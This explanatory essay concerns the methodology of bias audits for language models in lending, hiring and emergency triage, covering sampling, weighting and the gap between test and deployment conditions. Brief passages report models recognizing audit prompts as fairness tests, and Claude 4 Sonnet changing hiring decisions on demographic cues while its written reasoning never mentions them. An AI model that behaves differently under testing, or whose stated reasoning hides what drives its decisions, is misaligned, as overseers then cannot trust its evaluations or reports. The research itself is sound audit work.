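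Matching makes each pair easier to interpret but changes which applicants the average describes. About 53% of eligible applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in Texas had no match, and weighting cannot supply the missing results. Some of these applications may come from cities with few comparable White neighborhoods. For some of these applicants, the comparison makes little sense because their city has no similar White neighborhood in which they could have applied.

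Agarwal and colleagues average each model's gap in denial rates across 15 combinations of state and group, counting each combination equally. The 44 pairs from Black neighborhoods in California therefore count as much together as the 1,690 from Hispanic neighborhoods there. Their detailed results also allow an average that counts each pair equally. The table shows both averages in percentage points.

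| Model | Each combination counts equally | Each pair counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The gaps shrink a little for every model, and the ranking stays the same. But the second column still covers only matched applications that lenders had denied, and lenders approve most applications. Nationally, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for comparable loans in 2023. If the denial rate were the same in the audited neighborhoods, Llama-3.1-8B's overall gap would be 1.7 points if it had a 10.4-point gap on denied applications and none on approved ones, and 10.4 points if the gap were the same on both. Measuring the overall gap would require testing approved applications too.

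Using denied applications did let the researchers compare the models' reasons for denial with the lenders'. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but its reasons differed. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-neighborhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighborhood versions. At most 78 pairs support this comparison, because Mistral denied only about a fifth of the 373 applications in that group.

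The public records also lack credit scores, which real lenders use. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighborhood because they had so little financial information. A lender's own files would provide this information, but outside researchers rarely have access to them.

### Who draws the sample

When an auditor needs a company's files, the company often decides which ones to provide. It might choose a quiet month, one product or the cases with the most complete paperwork, perhaps only to save time or protect customers' privacy. Even then, the auditor faces the same problem as with cases that staff volunteer, and post-stratification would not recover difficult cases that the company left out.

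The auditor can avoid much of this problem by drawing the sample. The company first lists every case from an agreed period, giving only each case's number, date and category. The auditor checks the total against a separate count, such as billing records, and then selects case numbers at random within each category. If privacy rules prevent the company from handing over the files, it can run the auditor's test on the selected cases and return the counts for each category, but the auditor then has to trust that the company ran the test correctly.

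Some files will still be missing. The auditor should report what share, because that share limits how far off the estimate can be, as it does for an empty stratum. An uncertainty of 5 percentage points would be minor for a model that flips in 40% of pairs but serious for one that flips in 3%.

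## How test conditions differ from deployment conditions

Weighting corrects the proportions of cases in an audit but does not change the *audit conditions*, meaning how the auditor tests the model: the input format, the prompt, the settings, the demographic cues and the absence of people around the model. In a hospital, a triage model might receive a nurse's notes about someone in the waiting room, while in an audit it receives a few standardized lines about a patient whom nobody is treating.

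### Two gaps between an audit and real use

An audit can have the wrong mix of cases, artificial conditions, both or neither.

| | Real conditions | Artificial conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Right mix of cases | A trial in which staff use the model for every patient who arrives | The Thessaloniki study, which ran about a year of past emergency visits through seven models |
| Wrong mix of cases | A hiring audit based on a tool's real decisions about other employers' applicants | The triage audit by Young and Matthews |

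Young and Matthews call for a study comparing triage with and without a model in a working emergency department. Such a trial could not compare two versions of the same visit that differ only in the patient's sex, because each patient arrives once, as a woman or a man. A hospital could test these counterfactual pairs by running the model on live records and on copies with the sex changed, without showing staff the output. The inputs would then be real, but the test would not measure how staff react to the model.

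The two gaps add up to the audit's total error. Let w_h be a stratum's share of the audit sample and W_h its share of the population. Let r_h be the result in the audit and d_h the result in real use. Then

audit average − real average = Σ (w_h − W_h) × r_h + Σ W_h × (r_h − d_h)

Weighting corrects the error that comes from the test's mix of cases, but not the error that arises when the gap within a type of case differs between the test and real use. In the toy example with chest pain, weighting reduced the overall gap from 5 points to 0.8. If the chest-pain gap were 15 points in real use instead of 10, the true overall gap would be 1.2 points.

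The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the deployed model had the same 10-point gap for chest pain but also a 4-point gap for every other complaint, which the audit's artificial conditions had hidden. The true average would be about 4.5 points, closer to the unweighted 5 than to the weighted 0.8. The unweighted figure would be nearly right by luck, and an auditor could know this only by testing under real conditions.

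### A vignette in place of a patient

Young and Matthews state that their audit tests "text-based ESI assignment from structured vignettes" and not triage. In triage, a nurse also sees how hard the patient is breathing and whether they seem confused, and hears from relatives or the ambulance crew how the symptoms developed. Nurses rely on this overall impression especially when choosing between levels 2 and 3, so the missing information matters most at the boundary on which the audit's demographic parity measure depends.

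The vignettes also word complaints in the short phrases that staff enter at triage, such as "Abd pain", but a system that patients type or talk to would receive longer and messier accounts. *Same Illness, Different Voice*, a 2026 study of clinical language models, found that the models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own way, even though the accounts state no race or income.

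### Invented names and other cues

Young and Matthews gave the patients in their vignettes first names that people readily associate with a particular gender and racial group. Many real patients have more ambiguous names, so the audit may exaggerate the effect of names. Real records can also reveal a patient's background in ways that the vignettes do not, for example through a surname, an address or an insurer.

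Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that a model can respond to indirect cues about race. They added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymized résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the bias shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representations of race, which suggests that race was part of the reason.

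### Hiring bias that appeared with a company description

In their main experiment, Karvonen and Marks varied the wording of prompts that asked models whether to interview job candidates. The candidates' résumés differed only in details that signaled race or gender, and the researchers always instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

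When the prompt included a description of Meta, Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A stated base rate, like the one in Priest's complaint prompt, could also affect the measured gap.

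Wherever a clear bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

An auditor using the simple prompt would have passed models that failed with a more realistic one. But most of the realistic prompts still lacked a detailed job description, and adding one could change the gaps again. A very low selection rate also leaves little room for a gap. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every candidate under the top-10% rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

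### One-word tests and longer tasks

Many standard bias tests require an answer that few users would request. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) calls these "trick tests" and compares one of them with three longer tasks. The trick test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to come next. The longer tasks are writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, describing a fictional user of a product, and writing a short exercise for English learners.

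One study ranked seven models from least to most biased on a short test and on longer tasks, using three measures of gender bias. The rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was always the least biased on the short test. It was the least biased in three of the nine comparisons on the longer tasks, which is the average expected from choosing a model at random.

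With only seven models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The study therefore gives no reason to trust the short test as a predictor of results on the longer tasks, but a moderate relationship is still possible. Results on the longer tasks also correlated only weakly with one another, averaging 0.04 to 0.18 across nine models. Results from a realistic test of bedtime stories may not predict results on language exercises, and Lum and colleagues recommend testing each use separately.

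### The same applications rated, approved and ranked

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the format of the question can reverse a bias. Martin Lukk's earlier audit of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

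Researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In each domain, they combined 12 invented applications with 40 pairs of names that signaled race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, approved or rejected it, or ranked four applications against each other, with ties allowed.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in three domains and three formats. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear. The result closest to significance was in lending, where the models rated applications with Black names 0.045 points higher than those with White names (interval 0.016 to 0.074). That interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, but the smallest of 36 p-values would have to be about 0.0014 or lower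 to pass the correction on its own. The advantage in hiring was similar, at 0.047 points.

To check that the ranking test could find a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

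The method clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the aid audit was only 0.067 positions.

The order of the list mattered about as much as any demographic detail. The application listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these effects includes zero, so order may not matter more. In real use, list order can create disparities between groups. For example, if an employer lists applicants alphabetically, groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet would benefit.

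### Whether the models recognized the test

In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. The table gives the results for the four kinds of ranking request.

| Four applications in the request | Ranked as ties | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
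| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with no racial contrast | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models usually recognized a transparent audit and gave identical applications the same rank. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that they were hiding a racial preference. The multiple-choice question overstates recognition, because the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of requests with no racial contrast. When they described single applications in their own words, they almost never called them fairness tests. The triage audit also showed models one case at a time, so they may not have recognized it as an audit.

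### What the null results exclude

In all three domains, the ratings rule out an advantage for Black applicants as large as the aid audit's 0.090 points. The rankings rule out less. After seeing the first results, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more rankings of individual hiring applications, which put an upper limit of 0.052 positions on the gap between Black and White candidates. That limit is below the aid audit's penalty of 0.067 positions, but that penalty was for Asian applicants, whom this test did not compare with White ones. In lending and triage, the ranking test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively.

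Combining the five models in Young and Matthews's triage audit could also hide a bias in one of them. The models' net differences against women average only 0.9 percentage points, because some models favored women and others favored men. If every flip moved the patient by one level, the average gap would be 0.009 of a level. Vohra and Ravikiran's study could reliably detect a racial gap of about 0.026 points in triage ratings on its own five-point scale, so a test of similar precision would probably miss a gap that small, even though DeepSeek's bias was substantial.

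Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, who found large gaps only after adding details about the employer. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts that named no employer and gave no decision criteria. They also allowed ties, so a reversal could still appear when a model must rank every applicant without ties. When they reran the original aid materials, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

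In one check, the researchers reworded the rating prompt, and under one version the models rated applications with Black names 0.42 points lower than those with White names. But in that part of the study the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which the models had already rated 0.43 points lower under the original wording. The apparent effect of the prompt came from this mix of applications, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications or gave each racial group an equal share of every application.

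### Settings, hosting services and staff

Auditors often turn off a model's reasoning and set its temperature to zero, while a company deploying the model may do neither. Vohra and Ravikiran reran the hiring ratings on two models with reasoning turned on, and the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. But in the triage audit, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised most models' flip rates, so auditors cannot assume that reasoning makes a model fairer or less fair.

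The company that hosts the model may matter too. Young and Matthews moved Gemini to another service for their follow-up tests. Its answers differed from those to the original vignettes 19.2% of the time when they swapped only the gender, and 18.0% of the time when they removed the name and gender. Judging by the number of follow-up answers, they seem to have reused the original answers from the first service. If so, changing the service may explain most of these differences, since identical inputs on the second service produced different answers only 0.4% of the time. A hospital that used another service could get different urgency levels for many patients from the same model.

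The triage audit also had no nurse who could overrule the model. Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every level 1 or 2 assignment. This would catch some overtriage, but it would miss a seriously ill woman whom the model had placed at level 3, because nobody would have to confirm level 3 assignments.

### Whether text-only bias is a lower bound

Young and Matthews acknowledge that their vignettes leave out non-verbal cues and conversation. They conclude that the bias they measured is "a lower bound on bias in richer clinical interactions". If they are right, a hospital using DeepSeek should expect a net disadvantage for women of at least 4.4 percentage points. They do not spell out the argument, but it seems to need four premises:

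1. A real encounter contains information that the vignette lacks.
2. Some of this information gives the model new ways to treat women and men differently.
3. The new differences disadvantage women, as DeepSeek's existing bias does.
4. Nothing else about real use reduces the existing bias enough to outweigh the new differences.

The first premise is true, and there is some evidence for the second. *Artificial Intolerance*, a 2026 study of nine models, found that all of them recommended less intensive care when clinical notes contained stigmatizing language. If staff use such language more often about women, a model that reads their notes could disadvantage women. Swapping the name and gender would not detect this, because both versions of the case would contain the same words.

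A speaker's voice can also affect a model's decisions. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, gave six models 170 clinical cases as text and as synthetic speech in 36 voices, then asked whether each patient needed surgery. One model recommended surgery for 85.3% of cases in young voices and 73.5% in old ones. Some of that gap may come from speech quality, because transcription software made more errors on the old voices (8.9% of words, compared with 6.1% for the young ones).

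The same study gives little support for the third premise. Half the models showed a significant gender gap when they answered directly, with the largest gap favoring surgery for male voices, but none did when they reasoned first. Hearing the case also lowered the overall surgery rate from 26.5% to 5.3% for GPT-4o-mini and raised it from 53.9% to 88.8% for DeSTA2.5, so adding a voice does not push every model the same way. Surgery rates also do not show how a voice would affect triage.

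The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model with few facts may fill the gaps with stereotypes, and more information could then reduce its bias. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found an average bias of 0.19 when descriptions of students were vague and 0.07 when they included concrete measures. On one question, the extra information reversed the bias. The models' answers blamed immigrant and working-class students more than others for lack of effort when descriptions were vague, but were more sympathetic to them when descriptions included concrete measures.

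The triage vignettes already include measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, so further details might reduce bias less than they did in the counseling study. The possible effects can be written as

bias in real use = k × bias in the audit + c

where k is the fraction of the original bias that remains and c is the bias added by new cues such as voice. For DeepSeek, the lower-bound claim requires c to be at least (1 − k) × 4.4 points. If k were 0.37, as the counseling figures would suggest, new cues would have to add at least 2.8 points against women. If they added 1 point, the bias in real use would be about 2.6 points. If k were 1 and new cues added 3 points, it would be 7.4. Nobody has measured k or c for triage, so the audit could either understate or overstate the bias.

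The 4.4-point figure is an average over a balanced sample, so it would not be a lower bound for the hospital even if all four premises held for every kind of case. The rough weighting by complaint, which put DeepSeek's F/M ratio at about 1.9, would lower the model's net difference to about 3.7 points if the flip rate and test conditions stayed the same.

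## What each sample can claim about deployment impact

An audit shows how a model's answers differ between groups. Whether those differences harm anyone also depends on how many people the model serves, how staff use its answers and what happens to a person who receives a wrong one.

### From a measured gap to harm

The expected harm from a disparity is a product of several quantities:

harm = N × Σ (W_h × d_h) × a × H

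- N is the number of cases from the disadvantaged group that the system handles, such as visits by women to a hospital in a year.
- W_h is the share of those cases in stratum h.
- d_h is the disparity in that stratum. In a paired triage audit, it is the net share of pairs in which the female version gets the less urgent level.
- a is the share of the model's answers that staff follow.
- H is the average harm from one wrong decision, for example in hours of delay or in deaths.

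An audit measures only d_h, and only under its own test conditions. The hospital's records supply N and W_h. Estimating a requires logs of the model in use, and estimating H requires data on what happened to patients.

The formula also assumes that a and H are the same for every kind of case. If they vary, they belong inside the sum:

harm = N × Σ (W_h × d_h × a_h × H_h)

Suppose that, per 1,000 visits, a model assigns too low a level to 5 women with chest pain and 5 with minor injuries. Staff follow 30% of its answers on chest pain and 90% on injuries. Following a wrong level seriously harms 1 in 20 chest-pain patients and 1 in 1,000 injured patients. The model's errors then seriously harm about 0.08 women per 1,000 visits. Using the average follow rate a and the average harm rate H would give 0.15, almost twice as many, because staff overrule the model most often where its errors are most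 dangerous.

### Chest pain in the triage audit

In the chest-pain cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. Young and Matthews do not state how many chest-pain pairs the sample contained. The table uses 1,168, which assumes that they made up an eighth of the 9,346 pairs.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips against the female version | 91 / 1,168 | 78 per 1,000 chest-pain pairs |
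| The same, at 8% prevalence | 78 × 0.08 | 6.2 per 1,000 visits by women |
| Flips after subtracting opposite ones | (91 − 10) / 1,168 | 69 per 1,000 chest-pain pairs |
| The same, at 8% prevalence | 69 × 0.08 | 5.5 per 1,000 visits by women |
| In a year at the Boston hospital | 5.5 × 24.4 | About 135 visits |

The last row uses the 407,428 eligible visits, which cover about nine years. Women made 53.8% of them, or about 24,400 a year.

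Subtracting the opposite flips corrects for DeepSeek's frequent random changes of answer, which should fall equally on both versions. The 10 flips against the male version suggest that about 10 of the 91 were also random. If some of the 10 instead reflect a real disadvantage for certain men, the subtraction hides it.

Sampling error alone puts the net figure between about 4.2 and 6.9 per 1,000 visits by women.

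### What the estimate assumes

The calculation depends on several assumptions that the audit did not test:

- The sample contains 1,168 chest-pain pairs. Nurses probably place few chest-pain patients at levels 4 and 5, so the category may have fallen short of an eighth. With 900 pairs, the net figure would be 7.2 per 1,000 visits by women.
- Chest-pain patients at the hospital have the same mix of urgency levels as those in the sample.
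- Chest pain is equally common among women and men. The published 8.0% covers both sexes. If the share were 7% among women, the net figure would be 4.9 per 1,000.
- The model responds in the same way to women's records and to men's records rewritten as women's. The sample contains both, but only women's records describe the women who would use the hospital.
- The hospital defines chest pain as the audit did. The audit's keywords include "palpitations", which another hospital might count separately.
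- The mix of complaints has not changed since 2011 to 2019.
- The hospital runs every visit through the same version of DeepSeek with the baseline prompt, and the model responds to live notes as it did to the vignettes.

The assumption about urgency could change the result most. In a perfectly balanced sample, levels 2 and 3 would supply 40% of the chest-pain pairs, but at the hospital they might account for 90% of chest-pain visits. The net disadvantage would be 12.5 per 1,000 visits by women if all of it came from those two levels, and 0.9 if none of it did. Young and Matthews could use the audit's data to determine how much came from those levels, because they know the urgency level of every pair.

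### Why this is not a count of harmed patients

The estimate of 135 a year counts model answers, not treatment delays. A flip also does not show which answer was right, since the model may have correctly placed the woman at level 3 and wrongly placed the man at level 2. The audit linked each case to hospital admission for its calibration check, so Young and Matthews could also count how many of the 91 flips involved patients who were later admitted. That would not prove that the less urgent level was wrong, but it would indicate how many of the patients were seriously ill.

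The same one-level change can also have different consequences. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, another account of the Bordeaux study, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) note that a move from ESI 3 to ESI 4 may mainly reflect how many resources the nurse expects the patient to need. On the French scale, a less urgent level more directly means a longer target time before seeing a doctor. They add that overtriage is often a deliberate safety margin, so rating men as too urgent is not equivalent to rating women as not urgent enough.

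A wrong answer does no harm if the nurse overrules it. Young and Matthews recommend that hospitals keep a log linking each model recommendation to the nurse's final decision. The log would show how often the two agree, but in some cases the nurse would have chosen the same level without the model. A hospital could identify these cases by asking nurses, for a random sample of visits, to record a level before they see the model's answer. It should also calculate the share of answers nurses accept separately for the cases that matter, because nurses might accept 90% of all answers but overrule most of those that rate chest pain too low.

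The effect of introducing a model also depends on how nurses treat women without it. Suppose unaided nurses already gave women with chest pain the less urgent level in a net 40 cases per 1,000. If a hospital switched to following DeepSeek in every case, that figure would rise by 29, to 69. A model with a net disadvantage of 20 per 1,000 would reduce the disparity, although an audit would still find it biased.

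These unknowns add far more uncertainty than sampling error does. Suppose staff follow between 20% and 90% of the model's answers, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 of the affected women suffer serious harm. The 135 answers a year would then seriously harm between about 0.1 and 6 women. The top of that range is 45 times the bottom, while the highest estimate from sampling error is less than twice the lowest. Testing more pairs would reduce only the sampling error.

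Guerra-Adames and colleagues made a similar projection for France. They multiplied 20.9 million emergency visits a year by the 48% they attribute to women and by a net difference of 1.1%, which gives a net total of about 110,000 visits a year in which women would be assigned a less urgent level. They call this an illustration and "not a count of harmed patients", since nobody has shown that the difference in their model's predictions occurs at the bedside or changes anyone's care. The calculation also applies one rate to every emergency department in France, whatever its mix of cases.

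The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, more than 200,000, because it uses the 2.1% rate. That rate counts the difference twice, which roughly doubles the projection. With 10 million visits, a one-point error in the rate changes the projection by 100,000 people.

### The case for prevalence weights

An estimate of total harm has to count each affected person once, so a complaint with five times as many patients should count five times as much if the disparity and its consequences are the same. An unweighted average of a sample perfectly balanced by complaint gives every complaint the same weight, however many patients it has. General medical complaints are about eight times as common at the hospital as back or joint pain, so each general medical patient would have about an eighth of the influence of a patient with back or joint pain.

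Prevalence can also change which problem looks largest. In the earlier rough estimate, DeepSeek had 170 flips against the female version and 121 against the male for general medical and trauma cases combined. If these two categories made up a quarter of the pairs and had the same gap, the net disadvantage for women was about 2.1 points in each, less than a third of the 6.9 points for chest pain. But general medical complaints account for 40.6% of visits, so women would be assigned a less urgent level for these complaints about 8.5 times per 1,000 visits, compared with 5.5 for chest pain.

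On these estimates, chest pain would account for only about 15% of the net disadvantage across all complaints. A hospital that looked only at the F/M ratios might fix the chest-pain problem and wrongly assume it had dealt with most of the bias.

### What a weighted average can hide

The objection to prevalence weighting is that small groups have little effect on the average. In the triage audit, DeepSeek's flip rates and F/M ratios imply that the female version is at a net disadvantage of 6.8 points among Hispanic patients and 4.2 points among White patients. The difference may be due to chance. But if it is real and the gap for Hispanic women doubled to 13.7 points, the hospital-wide average gap would rise by only about half a point, because Hispanic patients make up 7.8% of visits.

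A severe problem can also be hard to see in a prevalence-weighted average. Patients at level 1, the sickest, account for 5.9% of visits, so a 10-point gap among them adds 0.6 points to the average. A 2-point gap at level 3 adds almost twice as much, although assigning the wrong level is probably more dangerous for a patient at level 1.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, apply this objection to the choice of test cases. They argue that the largest groups dominate the results of a random sample, while the smallest may have too few cases for anyone to notice a failure. Of 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks, they found only three that explicitly considered groups of people when building a dataset.

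One of their examples is a system that detects hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of online text would come mostly from Brazil, which has by far the most speakers. The word "bicha" is a slur there but means a queue in Portugal. A detector trained and tested mainly on Brazilian text could wrongly flag people in Portugal for writing about queues, with little effect on its average score.

Bergman and colleagues propose *subject-domain representation*, in which the sample covers the full range of relevant cases for each group rather than an equal number from each. For example, if Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, despite its smaller population.

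They also point out that giving a small group more weight has the same effect as copying the few cases already in the sample, so it adds none of the variety the sample missed. If an audit includes three Angolan posts, weighting them more heavily can't show how the detector would handle a phrase that appears in none of them.

This is a strong argument about which cases to test, but it does not show that the average should ignore prevalence. An auditor can sample for coverage and weight the results by prevalence, as long as the selection within each group is random. If experts instead handpick unusual phrases to cover the full range, weighting by country would restore Portugal's share of speakers, but the Portuguese examples would still contain too many rare phrases. To estimate the average, the auditor would need to know how often each phrase occurs or draw a separate random sample.

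### Severity weights, equal weights and the choice of average

The simplest reply to the objection is to report each stratum's result beside the average. An auditor can then set two limits, one for the average gap and one for the gap in any stratum with enough cases. If both limits were 5 points, the toy model from the start would pass on the average, where its gap is 0.8 points, but fail on chest pain, where its gap is 10. Checking each stratum also respects the idea that a group of any size can have a fair complaint about how a model treats it.

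Another reply is to weight openly by severity. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) combine 12 bias tests into one score for each model. Tests in the severe category, which covers medicine, law, hiring and mental health, get a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation get 2, and news summaries and chatbots get 1. They acknowledge that these categories involve subjective judgment, and users can change the weights. Medical translation, for example, would belong in the severe category.

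Mekky and colleagues' results also show why an auditor should publish the scores behind an average. They report that GPT-4.1 ranks second of eight models without severity weights, with a score of 60.3, and fifth with them. But the plain average of the 12 scores in their table is 48.6, which puts GPT-4.1 fifth without the weights too. The weights change no model's score by more than about 3 points, so the large change in rank seems to come from an error in the unweighted column.

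An estimate of harm needs both severity, which corresponds to H in the impact formula, and prevalence, which is W_h. HALF weights only by severity, so a medical tool with a thousand users counts three times as much as a chatbot with a hundred million.

If nobody can agree on a severity weight, the auditor can report the value at which the conclusion changes. On the rough figures for DeepSeek, wrong levels for chest pain would cause more total harm than wrong levels for general medical complaints if each one were at least 1.5 times as harmful. A doctor may be confident that the ratio is greater than 1.5 without being able to give an exact number.

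Using equal weights is also a judgment. It treats every stratum as equally important, whatever its size or severity, and the weights depend on how the auditor divides the cases. The triage audit has separate categories for chest pain, abdominal pain and other pain, which would make up 37.5% of a perfectly balanced sample. If Young and Matthews had put all pain in one category, it would have made up 17%. At the hospital, the three categories account for 26.6% of visits.

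Bergman and colleagues make the same point about groups. A dataset contains some groups and not others, so an evaluator who declines to choose which groups to include still makes a choice by using it.

An auditor can report more than one average, as *PowerBench* (2026) does in testing 24 language models for bias in how they respond to requests that would shift power. It gives results with every model weighted equally and with each model weighted by its share of real requests. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received so many requests that the usage-weighted results have an effective number of only 5.3 models. Repeating the analysis without it raised the effective number to 12.4, and the results on nationality, AI agents and the range between languages still held. The main results include GPT-5.6 Luna because its large share of requests was real.

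By the formula PowerBench uses, 1 / Σ W², the hospital's eight complaint categories are equivalent to about 4.5 equally common ones. A triage auditor could likewise compute a second weighted average without general medical complaints to show how much the result depends on that category.

### What each design allows an auditor to say

The table gives wording that each design supports in a paired audit of triage. It assumes that the auditor drew cases at random, within each stratum if the sample is stratified, and knows every stratum's share. For live traffic, it also assumes that the auditor runs a copy of each woman's case with the sex changed and doesn't show staff the answer to the copy. The example numbers use DeepSeek's rough weighted gap of 3.7 points.

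| Claim | Balanced, unweighted | Balanced, weighted | Representative | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disparity exists | "The female version got less urgent levels on our test cases." | "The female version got less urgent levels on average across the hospital's mix of cases." | Same as weighted | "In March, women got less urgent levels than male copies of their cases." |
| It is larger in one stratum | "The gap was larger for chest pain in our sample." | "The gap was larger for chest pain at the hospital's mix of urgency levels." | Same as weighted, if there are enough chest-pain cases | "In March, the gap was larger for chest pain," if there are enough cases |
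| One model is worse than another | "Model A had a larger gap on our mix of cases." | "Model A had a larger gap on the hospital's mix of cases." | Same as weighted | "Model A had a larger gap in March," if both models ran on the same cases |
| The average gap in use | No claim | "We project a gap of 3.7 points, if the model behaves in use as it did in our test." | Same as weighted | "The gap was 3.7 points in March." |
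| The number of people affected | No claim | "We project about 900 more women than men a year with the less urgent answer, on matched cases." | Same as weighted | "In March, the model gave about 75 more women than male copies the less urgent answer." |

A weighted sample and a representative one support the same claims because they estimate the same averages, though with different precision.

An unweighted balanced sample can show that a model is biased on some cases, which may be enough reason to delay its use or investigate further. Auditors can also use the sample to compare models within a stratum. But a comparison of the models' overall averages applies only to the sample's mix of cases, because a different mix could reverse the ranking.

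Only a sample of live traffic can measure the gap between women and men in actual use. The auditor still needs copies of each prompt with only the gender changed, because otherwise the audit would compare women with men who may also differ in other ways.

The auditor cannot tell from any column how many patients the model harmed. That also requires the staff's final decisions and some evidence of what would have happened to the same patients without the model. A large enough trial that randomly assigns shifts to work with or without the model could provide this.

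Some of Young and Matthews's wording fits the first column well. Under a chart of flips by complaint, they explain that the rates are disagreements between two versions of a case and "not validated clinical harm estimates". Their main DeepSeek result would also fit if they wrote that the female version got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version "on a sample balanced by urgency and complaint".

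### What an audit should disclose

Readers can check these claims only if the auditor publishes enough detail. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes an Audit Disclosure Standard with nine items. It applies to audits that compare several ways of making a classifier fairer and recommend one, when the race or sex of some people is missing. The items fall into three groups:

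- What the audit compared: the methods it considered, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that made identical predictions.
- How to judge the comparison: how much the result changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete data, how many labels are missing, and whether some groups are missing more often than others.
- Who bears the cost: gaps for combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is.

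Tomar supports the standard with tests on US census data. Rerunning the audit with complete race and sex labels, a new random seed and a new sample of rows changed the recommended method in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the labels changed it in 37.3%. Reporting only the 37.3% would be misleading, because it might suggest that missing data makes audits unreliable.

Flip rates in language model audits have the same problem. DeepSeek's 12.0% flip rate is little evidence of sensitivity to gender, because its flip rate on identical text is 11.9%.

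Tomar notes that New York City's Local Law 144 already requires parts of the standard. But none of the nine items covers the mix of cases or the weights, so an auditor could disclose everything on the list and still present the average of a balanced sample as the gap in deployment.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), a study of stereotypes, comes closer to filling this gap. It tested eight models on 200 stereotype statements, using 401 prompt templates that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the perspective, the tone and the wording. The choice of prompt mattered a good deal. Across five wordings of the same question, the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of model-statement pairs. Some of that was random, since asking an identical question three times changed 6.3% of answers, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings.

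Gan and colleagues then compared ways of allocating 200 questions per model, using the average over 18 kinds of prompt as the reference. An audit with a single template was off from this average by 10.6 percentage points, while a random sample across all the prompts was off by only 1.9. Stratifying by kind of prompt gave almost the same error, 1.8 points.

The reference gives each of the 18 kinds of prompt equal weight. Five of them assign the model a role, such as a military expert or a policy maker, so roles account for 28% of the score. Users of an ordinary chatbot may rarely ask it to play a military expert. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights "encode coverage, not deployment frequency". They also call the reference score "neither intrinsic nor deployment-weighted" and caution that claims about an application need a validated target distribution.

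The paper's most useful idea for other auditors is a table that lists a limit for each source of evidence. The entry for the main experiment includes "not deployment-weighted", and the entry for the human checks includes "not prevalence-weighted". But the table is in the supplement, so a reader who goes straight to the results would miss it. Other auditors could print such limits next to their results.

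A label prevents one misreading, but a hospital needs more than the label to calculate its own figure. The next table adds the items needed for weighting and shows which of them the triage audit provides.

| What to disclose | In the triage audit |
|---|---|
| The target population, with place and dates | Source hospital and years, but no target for deployment |
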